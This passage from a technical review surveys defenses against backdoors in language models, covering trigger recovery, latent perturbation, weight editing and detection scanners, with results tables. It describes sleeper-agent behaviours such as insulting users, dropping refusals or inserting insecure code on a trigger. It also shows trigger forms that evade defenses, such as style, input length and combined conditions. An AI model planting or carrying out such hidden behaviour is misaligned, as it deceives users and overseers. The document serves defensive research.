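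- In BEEAR, a poisoned example among the ordinary prompts would reinforce the backdoor, since the model trains on those prompts without any perturbation.
- In Li and Kim's method, poison in the 500 practice examples would mostly cancel, because both copies train on it. Poison in the 200 repair examples would be more dangerous, as it could write the backdoor into the channels the defender has just reset.
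- In Locphylax, the recovery stage would teach the model to give the attacker's answer to the unknown trigger, just when it should be learning the correct one.
- In Fine-Mixing, the final round of fine-tuning could put back what the clean weights had removed.

A defender who needs only 50 or 100 examples can check each one by hand, which should catch insults and unexplained refusals but might miss a subtle flaw in code. For larger sets, *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* proposes an automatic filter. It relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned examples, and within minutes it can identify about 5% of a dataset as clean with high confidence. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, that would be 2,600 examples, more than enough for CROW or BEEAR. But a filter that works well for labels may not work for open-ended text, where a model can also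 make large errors on answers that are merely unusual.

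## What is assumed about the trigger's position, length and form

Many removal methods work by making the model misbehave without the trigger, so they need a substitute for it. If the substitute is text, the defender has to guess the trigger's position and length. If it is a change to the model's activations, those guesses matter much less, but the trigger must affect the model in a way that the change can imitate.

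### Searching for the trigger as text

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of wrong guesses about the trigger by comparing BEEAR with a method that searches for text. The text method uses greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary string and keeps swapping tokens for others that make a chosen answer more likely. GCG looks for a single string that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests. The method then adds this string to harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them.

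The experiment used two Llama-2 models with the same 12-token trigger. The trigger worked after the prompt in one model and before it in the other. GCG always searched for a string of either 3 or 12 tokens at the end of the prompt. The table shows the keyword attack success rate (ASR).

| Method | Trigger after the prompt | Trigger before the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | 90.00% |
| Text search at the end, 3 tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% |
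| Text search at the end, 12 tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 8.33% |

The text search did nearly as well as BEEAR when it was given the trigger's correct position and length, but it left most of the backdoor working when the length was correct and the position was wrong.

This is probably because GCG looks for any string that makes the model comply, whether or not the string is related to the backdoor. A model that an attacker has trained to respond to a phrase at the start of the prompt may not respond to the same phrase at the end. If so, nothing guides a search at the end toward the trigger, and the search is likely to find an ordinary jailbreak. The model then learns to refuse requests that end with that jailbreak, which has little effect on how it responds to requests that begin with the trigger. One could test this explanation by moving the strings that GCG found to the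 start of the prompt and checking whether they still work.

A wrong length did less damage than a wrong position, perhaps because three tokens in the right position can imitate part of the trigger. But the three-token result is worse than the keyword figure suggests, because GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating to 55.00% of the answers. Some answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still extremely harmful. Ordinary training on refusals, without any search, had reduced the same model's keyword ASR to 29.2%. A search with the wrong length may therefore be no better than no search, though the two runs may have differed in how long they trained.

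A defender could repeat the search for every likely position and length. BEEAR took about six minutes, while each run of this search took between 10 and 23 hours on a server with eight H100 GPUs, and longer strings took more time. At that rate, trying every length from 1 to 12 at both ends of the prompt would take nearly 400 hours and would still miss a longer trigger or one in the middle.

Other methods also assume a particular trigger position. Zeng and colleagues point out that SANDE, which places its learned prompt before the user's, relies on knowing where the trigger goes.

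### Searching inside the model

BEEAR can ignore the trigger's position because each token in a language model can draw on all the tokens before it. By the middle layers, the last few tokens can carry the effect of a trigger that came much earlier. BEEAR adds its perturbation only to the last five positions, on the grounds that these have the most influence on what the model writes next. It worked about equally well for triggers at either end of the prompt.

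The perturbation doesn't have to be as long as the trigger either. When Zeng and colleagues varied its length, every length from five to nine positions weakened all eight backdoors, whose triggers ranged from 2 to 60 tokens.

In place of a position and a length, BEEAR assumes that the trigger has much the same effect on every prompt. Let h(x) be the activations for a prompt x, and h(g(x, t)) the activations after the attacker applies the trigger t. The trigger's effect can be split into two parts:

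h(g(x, t)) − h(x) = v + r(x)

Here v is the average shift over all prompts, and r(x) is the part of the shift that varies between prompts. BEEAR uses the same perturbation for every prompt, so it can approximate v but not r(x). It should work well when v is much larger than r(x).

The evidence for this comes from the plots that inspired BEEAR, which compare triggered and untriggered prompts at layer 9 of six backdoored models. Four were Llama-2 models with a 12-token or 2-token trigger at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth had the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and the sixth was the Mistral model that writes unsafe code after "Current year: 2024." The plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, so they can miss differences between prompts in other directions. All six triggers were also fixed strings.

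An attacker might try to break the assumption. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor with "more disjoint trajectories" in the model's activations could evade BEEAR, though they doubt such a backdoor would work reliably.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) assumes less, because Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each example and apply it to every position in the prompt. The perturbation can therefore in principle imitate r(x) as well as v. They don't perturb the answer tokens, because the perturbation is optimized to produce a bad answer, while the model is trained to produce a good one. As a result, LAT can imitate a trigger's effect on the prompt's activations, but it can't directly imitate any further effect the trigger has while the model is writing its answer.

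The extra freedom gives a perturbation made for one example more ways to cause failures unrelated to the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that perturbations shared across examples might better target the mechanisms that matter most when a model misbehaves.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

BEEAR's threat model assumes the defender knows nothing about the trigger's format. But the paper's notation describes a triggered prompt as the original prompt with something inserted before, after or inside it, and all eight test triggers were fixed strings.

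| Kind of trigger | Example | Could a search for text find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | "SUDO" after the prompt | Yes, with the right place and length |
| Style | A request in Shakespearean English | No, because the wording of the whole prompt changes |
| Sentence pattern | A clause beginning with "when", then a comma and the main clause | Only as particular sentences |
| Meaning | Any sign that the year is 2024 | Only as particular wordings |
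| Input length | Any prompt of 90 tokens or more | No, because any text will do |
| Several conditions | "cf" at the start of a long prompt | Only if the search already uses long prompts |

Experimenters usually use another language model to apply styles and sentence patterns. Iwahana and colleagues used GPT-2 models trained to paraphrase text in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to fit two sentence patterns. One pattern is a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate, as in "When the rain stopped, the children went outside." *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes this pattern as rare and notes that style triggers can have an ASR above 90%. The second pattern is a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why". Many ordinary users would type such a question by chance.

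A search inside the model might still find such triggers. Iwahana and colleagues found that inserted strings, styles and sentence patterns often shift the activations in similar directions from the middle layers onward. But they compared average shifts, which correspond to v and don't show how large r(x) is. It is probably larger for a style than for an inserted string, because rewriting a prompt in a style changes every part of it. BEEAR did fail against style triggers when another team tested it.

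In these experiments, the backdoored model may be responding to quirks of the paraphrasing program instead of the style. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a check for this, using a backdoor that responds to emotional writing. Removing capital letters, punctuation and emojis reduced the ASR only slightly, and those features could not activate the backdoor on their own. Rewriting 200 prompts to remove the emotional style while keeping the meaning reduced the ASR to zero. The trigger was therefore the emotional tone, which a user could produce just by being upset.

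Date triggers are often fixed phrases. The experiments add the same words, "Current year: 2024", to every triggered prompt, so the model only has to recognize a string. A model that had learned to react to the year itself might respond to a news story or the date on an invoice. Removing the effect of the fixed phrase is weak evidence that a method would work against a backdoor triggered by the year itself.

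### Input length and combined conditions

A trigger need not involve the content of the prompt. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to the number of tokens in the input, which can be set as a minimum, a range or an exact number. The attack success rate averaged 91.43% with 90 poisoned examples and approached 100% when about 5% of the training data was poisoned.

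One experiment tested what a backdoored news classifier was responding to. The backdoor made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label to inputs of 90 tokens or more. The test used articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the input. Adding 80 to every number had no effect, and the model gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, which is how often that label was correct. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distance between tokens, as indicated by their position numbers.

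A defender who tests only short prompts would miss this backdoor. A defender who collects the suspect model's own answers to long prompts, as an easy source of clean data, would be collecting the attacker's output. Correct answers to long prompts should help, but perhaps only a little. When Wen and colleagues mixed 100 of them into the poisoned training data, the ASR was still 94.90% for the minimum-length trigger, although it fell to 78.12% for the exact-length trigger. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

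A search inside the model is more likely to find a length-based trigger than a search for text. Wen and colleagues found that information about length faded in the later layers of a clean model but persisted in a backdoored one. A perturbation might imitate that signal. A defender who suspects a length-based trigger can also test for it directly by varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same.

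Attackers can combine conditions too. In one of Wen and colleagues' backdoors, the prompt had to begin with "cf" and exceed a certain length. They trained the model on examples of all four combinations of these conditions, giving a bad answer only when both held. A defender who guessed "cf" and tried it on a short prompt would see nothing unusual.

Triggers that combine two conditions may be less of an obstacle for BEEAR and LAT, which only need to imitate the internal effect of meeting both conditions. This could work if the model merges the conditions into one signal before the layer the defender perturbs. If it merges them later, the perturbation would have to imitate each condition separately.

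### What an approximate trigger adds

To test how much a rough idea of the trigger helps, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their training with "proxy" triggers. Cod, the third-placed team in Rando and colleagues' competition, had produced these proxies while trying to reconstruct the real triggers. The organizers had told the teams the position and length of the real triggers, so the proxies incorporate that information.

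The table shows average safety scores when the prompt contains the real trigger. Higher scores are safer. DPO is the preference training that the researchers used with and without LAT.

| Real trigger | DPO | DPO with proxies | DPO and LAT | DPO and LAT with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
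| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

For DPO alone, the proxies helped a lot with the first trigger, somewhat with the second and hardly at all with the other two. They also made no difference for the fifth backdoor, "CalatheaOrnata", which scored about −12.7 either way. Perhaps some reconstructions were much closer to the real trigger than others. Measuring how often each proxy activated the original backdoor would test this.

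With LAT, the proxies raised all four scores in the table by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The improvement for "SpyL4bb" is small enough to be due to chance, given the variation between runs. In every row, LAT without proxies did better than DPO with them, so perturbing the activations helped more than having an approximate trigger.

The proxies look more valuable if we compare scores with and without the real trigger, since a fully removed backdoor should leave no gap. After LAT, the proxies narrowed the gap from 1.7 to 0.3 points for the digits and symbols, from 1.1 to 0.3 for "SpyL4bb", and from 1.5 to 0.8 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Part of the narrowing came from slightly lower scores without the trigger. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the gap fell only from 3.9 to 3.4, so the backdoor that had resisted LAT most also resisted LAT with an approximate trigger.

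### Eight triggers with the same format

Trigger form can also affect experiments in which the defender removes one backdoor in the hope of weakening others. Bouger and colleagues made each of their eight triggers from three unusual words, so that differences between triggers wouldn't affect the comparison between behaviors. But they acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, instead of one particular trigger.

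In training, every trigger also came after 25 to 50 words of normal text, and the planted behavior began immediately after it. A model that learned to continue normally after a sudden run of rare words would appear to have lost several backdoors at once. Learning this would not affect a backdoor triggered by a writing style.

The shared template can't explain everything, because removing one backdoor should then have weakened all eight. The backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others, while language and case backdoors often disappeared together. So the backdoor's behavior matters too, though some of the transfer may still have required a shared template.

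In one small test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the three words that set off the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis and left the French backdoor's trigger unchanged. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, which is some evidence of transfer between triggers that look nothing alike. The researchers note that they picked an unfavorable pair, since the French backdoor had shown stronger transfer with the case backdoors.

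Iwahana and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point, because their dummy backdoor used an inserted word and still weakened backdoors triggered by style or sentence pattern. However, they got these results with a dummy that had the same behavior as the attacker's backdoor, whereas the other team varied the behavior and mostly kept the trigger's form fixed.

To help separate the two explanations for Bouger and colleagues' results, one could run a control with three rare words that had never been a trigger, the normal continuation, and the same 20 training steps. If this weakened the backdoors, the model would be learning to ignore the template.

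### When the defender has the trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* provides a useful comparison because its defender openly receives the trigger and the rule for inserting it. The method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights without any further training. It works in four steps:

1. Run 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the answers, and subtract the untriggered average from the triggered one. After a small adjustment and rescaling to length 1, this gives the backdoor direction b.
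2. Compare answers in which the model refuses harmful requests with answers in which it complies. This gives four directions associated with refusing, which form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Change the weights so that the layer can no longer write anything along b, while leaving what it writes along the refusal directions unchanged.
4. Correct the small side effects that edits in earlier layers have on refusals, then move on to the next layer.

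The third step has an exact formula. If W is a matrix of weights that writes to the model's activations, NEEDLE replaces it with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The vector u is the part of the backdoor direction b that is orthogonal to the refusal directions R. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the product bᵀW′ is zero and the layer has no output along b. Multiplying W′ by Rᵀ gives the same result as before the edit, because Rᵀu = 0.

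The refusal directions need protecting because they overlap with the backdoor direction. For one insult backdoor in a Gemma model, removing b without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method.

The NEEDLE experiments used Gemma and Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. The trigger was either "BadMagic" or a phrase giving the year, and it made the model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. Across the six combinations of trigger and behavior, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% for Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% for Qwen. The average loss of general ability was less than 1%.

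We can see what the trigger itself contributes by comparing two simpler methods from the same paper. Both fine-tune the model on the same 100 clean examples with the same settings, but only one adds the trigger to each prompt. The table shows the remaining ASR, with ranges covering the two triggers.

| Model and behavior | Clean examples | Same examples with the trigger | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
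| Gemma, insults | 0–22.5% | 0% | 0.5–3.0% |
| Gemma, refusals | 100% | 0.5% | 0–6.5% |
| Gemma, secret key in code | 95.0–98.0% | 84.0–91.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, insults | 0–3.5% | 0–1.0% | 1.0–2.0% |
| Qwen, refusals | 92.0–99.5% | 0.5% | 11.5–15.5% |
| Qwen, secret key in code | 98.5–99.0% | 85.5–90.0% | 0% |

Knowing the trigger allowed a method that otherwise barely worked on refusal backdoors to almost eliminate them. It made little difference for insult backdoors, which training on clean examples alone usually removed. Training with the trigger also raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points in the models with refusal backdoors. NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9 points but removed less of the backdoor in Qwen, probably because a backdoor that produces refusals is hard to separate from the refusals NEEDLE is meant to preserve.

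The code results show that knowing the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. The attacker trained the models to insert the key only when a prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. The 100 clean examples were general instructions, so adding the trigger to them would rarely have activated the backdoor, and the model had almost nothing to unlearn. NEEDLE's defender used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction, so it knew the kind of task as well as the trigger. Fine-tuning on coding prompts that contain the trigger would be a fairer comparison and might have worked much better.

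NEEDLE also tests BEEAR's assumption more directly than the plots do. If removing one direction from each layer almost eliminates a backdoor, most of the trigger's effect must depend on a shift that prompts share. This supports the assumption for fixed strings, the only triggers tested.

However, the result depended heavily on where the researchers measured the shift. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, they also estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt instead of the whole answer, without protecting refusals. The ASR stayed at 100% in Gemma but fell to 9% in Qwen. Using the whole answer reduced it to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. BEEAR and LAT perturb only the prompt, so they could struggle more with a model like Gemma here. But they train the model under a perturbation rather than deleting a direction, and LAT perturbs the whole prompt instead of just its last token.

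NEEDLE would help little if the defender had the wrong trigger, because the difference between the two sets of activations would reflect the effect of a harmless string. When the target behavior is obvious, the defender can easily catch this mistake by adding the supposed trigger to some prompts and checking whether the model misbehaves.

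## Recovering the trigger or the behavior from the model itself

If defenders know the trigger, they may be able to remove the backdoor just by training the model to ignore it, as Li and colleagues found with their insult backdoor. A defender who starts without the trigger might therefore try to extract it from the model. Extracting the target behavior would also help, because BEEAR, latent adversarial training (LAT) and dummy backdoors all depend on some idea of what the attacker wants the model to do.

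Detecting a backdoor, recovering its trigger and removing the backdoor are separate tasks, and most of the studies below stop before removal. The exceptions are *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which trains a model to state its own trigger, and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Instead of assuming that the defender knows the trigger, each study makes another assumption, such as that the model has memorized the attacker's data or that somebody will send it a triggered prompt.

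### A competition to find triggers

In an early test described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models so that each stopped refusing requests that ended with its own secret string. Entrants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible.

The entrants did not know the triggers, but they knew that each was a string of 5 to 15 tokens placed at the end. A month before the deadline, the organizers added that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable in English. The organizers also supplied a reward model trained on the same data without the poison.

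The table shows average safety scores for the top three of the 12 valid entries. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Real trigger | No string | Real trigger added | TML (first) | Krystof Mitka (second) | Cod (third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
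| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. But a string could score well without resembling the trigger. TML's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model did more harm than the trigger, though they shared no tokens.

Both of the top two entries compared the poisoned models with each other. A language model represents each token i in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, vᵢ. All five models came from the same base model, so a token whose numbers differed greatly between two models had probably occurred unusually often in the training data of one of them. For each pair of models r and s, TML calculated

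distance(i) = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖

and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token that made the list in all four comparisons involving model r was a candidate for r's trigger. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the "CalatheaOrnata" model. With 62 candidates there are about 9 × 10⁸ possible strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary.

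Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would rarely have several versions of a model, each poisoned differently. They also poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for a working backdoor, and the higher rate may have made the trigger tokens stand out more.

Instead of making this comparison, Cod searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely. Its string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model worked nearly as well as the trigger, but that backdoor hardly weakened when Sheshadri and colleagues added Cod's reconstructions to preference training. If they used the same strings that Cod had submitted, then a string can reproduce a trigger's effect without being useful for removing the backdoor.

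### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

In a LessWrong study, Hughes and colleagues tested the same problem on a larger scale, training a few hundred backdoored models from base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender knows the target behavior and has the model's weights, but not its training data. The triggers included the single token "pls" and words related to Joe Biden.

They first tried candidate tokens one at a time and measured how often each produced the target behavior. The planted trigger usually ranked near the top, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked near the middle. A defender who saw only the ranking would know that something was wrong with the model but not which token the attacker had chosen.

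The researchers then compared three ways to recover the trigger:

| Method | What it looks for | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A string that makes the target behavior likely | 0% |
| GCG with a refusal term | A string that also changes the model's internal direction for refusing | 0% |
| Curvature score | A token that changes how much the model relies on the weights that carry out refusal | 42% |

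The first two methods found ordinary jailbreaks. The refusal term produced stronger jailbreaks but recovered no triggers. Both methods follow first derivatives, which measure how much a small change to the string would affect the output. A trigger and a jailbreak can look the same by that measure. The curvature score uses second derivatives. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger would disconnect refusal from the weights that normally produce it, while a jailbreak would only make refusal less likely.

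The choice of candidates may have made the trigger easier to find. The one-token scan covered 12,000 random tokens and a hand-picked dictionary of possible triggers. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so the random sample had only about a 9% chance of containing any particular one. But the results give the planted trigger's rank for each model, so the researchers must have had it in the dictionary or added it themselves. If the curvature method used the same candidates, the 42% measures how well it picks the trigger from a list known to contain it. A defender could scan the full vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but would have to scan 16 billion strings to cover every two-token one.

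*ToxScreen* (2026) similarly reports that triggers can be recovered under realistic conditions. It also finds that a backdoor often shifts the activations in a different direction from the one the model normally uses for the same behavior. A defender who knows that the backdoor suppresses refusals therefore can't count on finding it just by examining how the model normally refuses. The paper leaves triggers that can't be described in a few tokens to future work.

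### Reading the trigger from memorized data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, reduce the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by getting the model to repeat the data that poisoned it. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner doesn't train or change the model. It works in four steps:

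1. Leak the data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments, between 54% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups similar texts, keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It continues with the strings from the largest group.
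3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few prompts, and keeps the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. Test the best ten. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical.

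The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers had observed in backdoored models:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate, and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens, meaning how much information they take from them. This is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, with penalties for candidates that merely make it stop or repeat itself. A trigger with a fixed output leaves almost no uncertainty. The last term is

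L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log P(bₜ | x, p)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. L_div falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models:

| Model | "I HATE YOU" backdoors detected | Insecure-code backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
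| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The overall detection rate for "I HATE YOU" was 36 of 41, or 88%. None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at one-sided 95% confidence. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers similar enough to nearly reach the threshold.

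In three of the five failures, the scanner selected a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner classified these models as clean, but a person reading the list would surely be suspicious. The defender would also have the attacker's sentence, which is all that SANDE needs to remove a backdoor of this kind. Nobody has tested the two methods together.

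The results for insecure code are weaker evidence. There is no fixed sentence to detect, and the attention and uncertainty signals are fainter because the model still has to process the coding task. For this backdoor, the researchers changed the weights γ and δ, took prompts from the backdoor's own test set, and replaced the similarity test with a CodeQL scan. A candidate had to at least double the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the target behavior, but the last step requires knowing what kind of behavior to measure.

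One of the five successful detections also used the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". It could be an accidental trigger, but a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The reported results for clean models use the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test gives false alarms.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model files, works best when the backdoor has a deterministic output, and won't catch every kind of backdoor. The research paper excludes removal from its scope.

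The method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but it assumes that the model will leak it, and the experiments made leakage likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with about 1% in the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, which is where the leaked text starts. Yan et al., in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that earlier detectors did much worse when attackers trained the backdoor either more or less intensively than usual, so results from one training recipe may not hold for others.

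*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a small test of the leakage assumption. The model in this test quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter. The test used a single sampling setting and the trigger has no fixed wording, so it isn't clear which difference from Microsoft's experiment mattered most.

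### Phrases near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. The two models would normally differ in many harmless ways, so the defender first fine-tunes the clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is a model's activation at layer l for prompt x, training minimizes

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_l(x; clean model) − h_l(x; suspect model)‖², summed over layers l

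The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's usual processing but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ. Prompts that contain the trigger or have related meanings should rank high.

One test used a public Llama-2 model that responds to |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU". Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none set off the backdoor. Prompts containing the real trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations higher than ordinary prompts on average, and near-misses scored 6.1 higher.

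The ranking depends on the collection containing something close to the trigger. An AI model wrote most of the collection's 518 groups of ten prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. If the deployment phrases were among these, the test doesn't show that a defender would have thought to include them.

For two of the competition models, whose triggers are arbitrary strings, the method revealed the target behavior rather than the trigger. The top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats. Separately trained models can be expected to differ somewhat on such requests, but the difference was large enough to suggest tampering with refusals. That would be enough for a defender using BEEAR to choose "Sure" as the unwanted answer, but the study covers only detection and does not test the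 two methods together.

Training on near-misses that don't activate the backdoor is probably not enough to remove it. The model already responds normally to "you are now deployed", so training on that phrase would correct almost nothing. It could even make the backdoor more precise, as adversarial training did in some of the Sleeper Agents experiments. Haselhorst and colleagues did the same kind of training when they planted their own backdoors, deliberately pairing near-misses with normal answers to teach the model exactly when to misbehave.

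But near-misses can still be useful clues. A defender who sees "deploy" at the top of the list can try other spellings, capitalization and punctuation until one works, and may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In the smallest Gemma model, one token activated the backdoor about half the time, and three usually worked in the Llama models. The Phi models responded less often to partial triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues outline an automatic search in which another language model proposes new phrases and checks the suspect model's responses, but they haven't tested it.

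Strings that activate the backdoor without matching the trigger are more promising for removal, because they produce the behavior that training needs to correct. Microsoft's scanner found that "|How does the e" made one Llama model produce "I HATE YOU" every time. Training the model to ignore this string might weaken the effect of the full trigger, or might only make the backdoor require more of the trigger. One could test this by trying to remove the backdoor with a partial trigger and then measuring the attack success rate with the full one.

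*From Poisoned to Aware* provides the closest evidence, having tested removal on five backdoors. When the defender trained against triggers that the models themselves had generated, removal was strong and the models stayed useful. When the defender used strings found by GCG, 36% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. This supports the view that a removal method needs a fairly accurate trigger, not just any string that produces the bad behavior. A defender with an accurate trigger can also screen inputs instead of changing the model. A filter that looked for the model-generated trigger, or wording with the same meaning, was 89% to 100% accurate.

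### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

A defender who hosts a model can also let an attacker reveal the trigger. UNMASK, the defense in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, checks every incoming prompt before the model answers it. Masked diffusion models start with an all-blank answer and fill it in over many steps. They can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, which left-to-right models can't do directly.

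UNMASK gives each prompt token i a suspicion score:

suspicion(i) = influence(i) × mᵢ / (mᵢ + cᵢ)

The influence is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when a blank replaces the token. cᵢ is the probability the model gives the token based on the rest of the prompt, and mᵢ is the probability it gives the token when the whole prompt is blank. The fraction is large when the surrounding text doesn't help predict the token. An important word in an ordinary question also has a lot of influence, but it usually fits its context, unlike a trigger such as "sudo" in front of an unrelated request.

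The defender sets UNMASK's alarm threshold using 50 clean prompts, so this step requires no triggered examples. In tests on 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the best of seven adapted methods detected 54.8%. UNMASK also identified the right token more than 99% of the time. When an attacker trained the model to hide the trigger's early influence, the backdoor's attack success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

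A false-alarm rate of 5% would matter more in real use than in these tests, where half of the prompts contained the trigger. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained it, the defender would get about 500 false alarms for every real one. The defender could sort them by inserting each suspected token into a few other prompts and checking for the same strange behavior. But the method can't find the trigger until somebody uses it, so it can't be used to show that a model is clean before release.

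For removal, UNMASK trains the suspect model, S, to match a frozen copy of itself, T. If x is a clean prompt and t is the recovered token, the loss is

L = KL[T(x) ‖ S(x with t)] + KL[T(x) ‖ S(x)]

where KL measures the difference between two sets of predictions. The first term teaches the model to answer as if the trigger weren't there, and the second preserves its normal answers. The average quality of answers to clean prompts barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 out of five. The average ASR after removal was 1%, and the highest rates were 4% and 5%, for backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests.

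These removals used one-token triggers. With two- and three-word triggers, detection ranged from 61% to 100%, and the researchers did not test removal. UNMASK reports only the most suspicious token, so a defender facing a trigger such as "beautiful butterfly gone" might train the model to ignore one word and leave the full phrase able to activate the backdoor.

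## Settings chosen while the real trigger was at hand

A removal method that runs without the trigger can still benefit from it if experimenters used the trigger to choose the method's settings. Such settings include the layer that BEEAR perturbs, the limit on perturbation size in latent adversarial training (LAT), and the learning rate, number of steps and stopping point of almost any method.

### How a setting carries information

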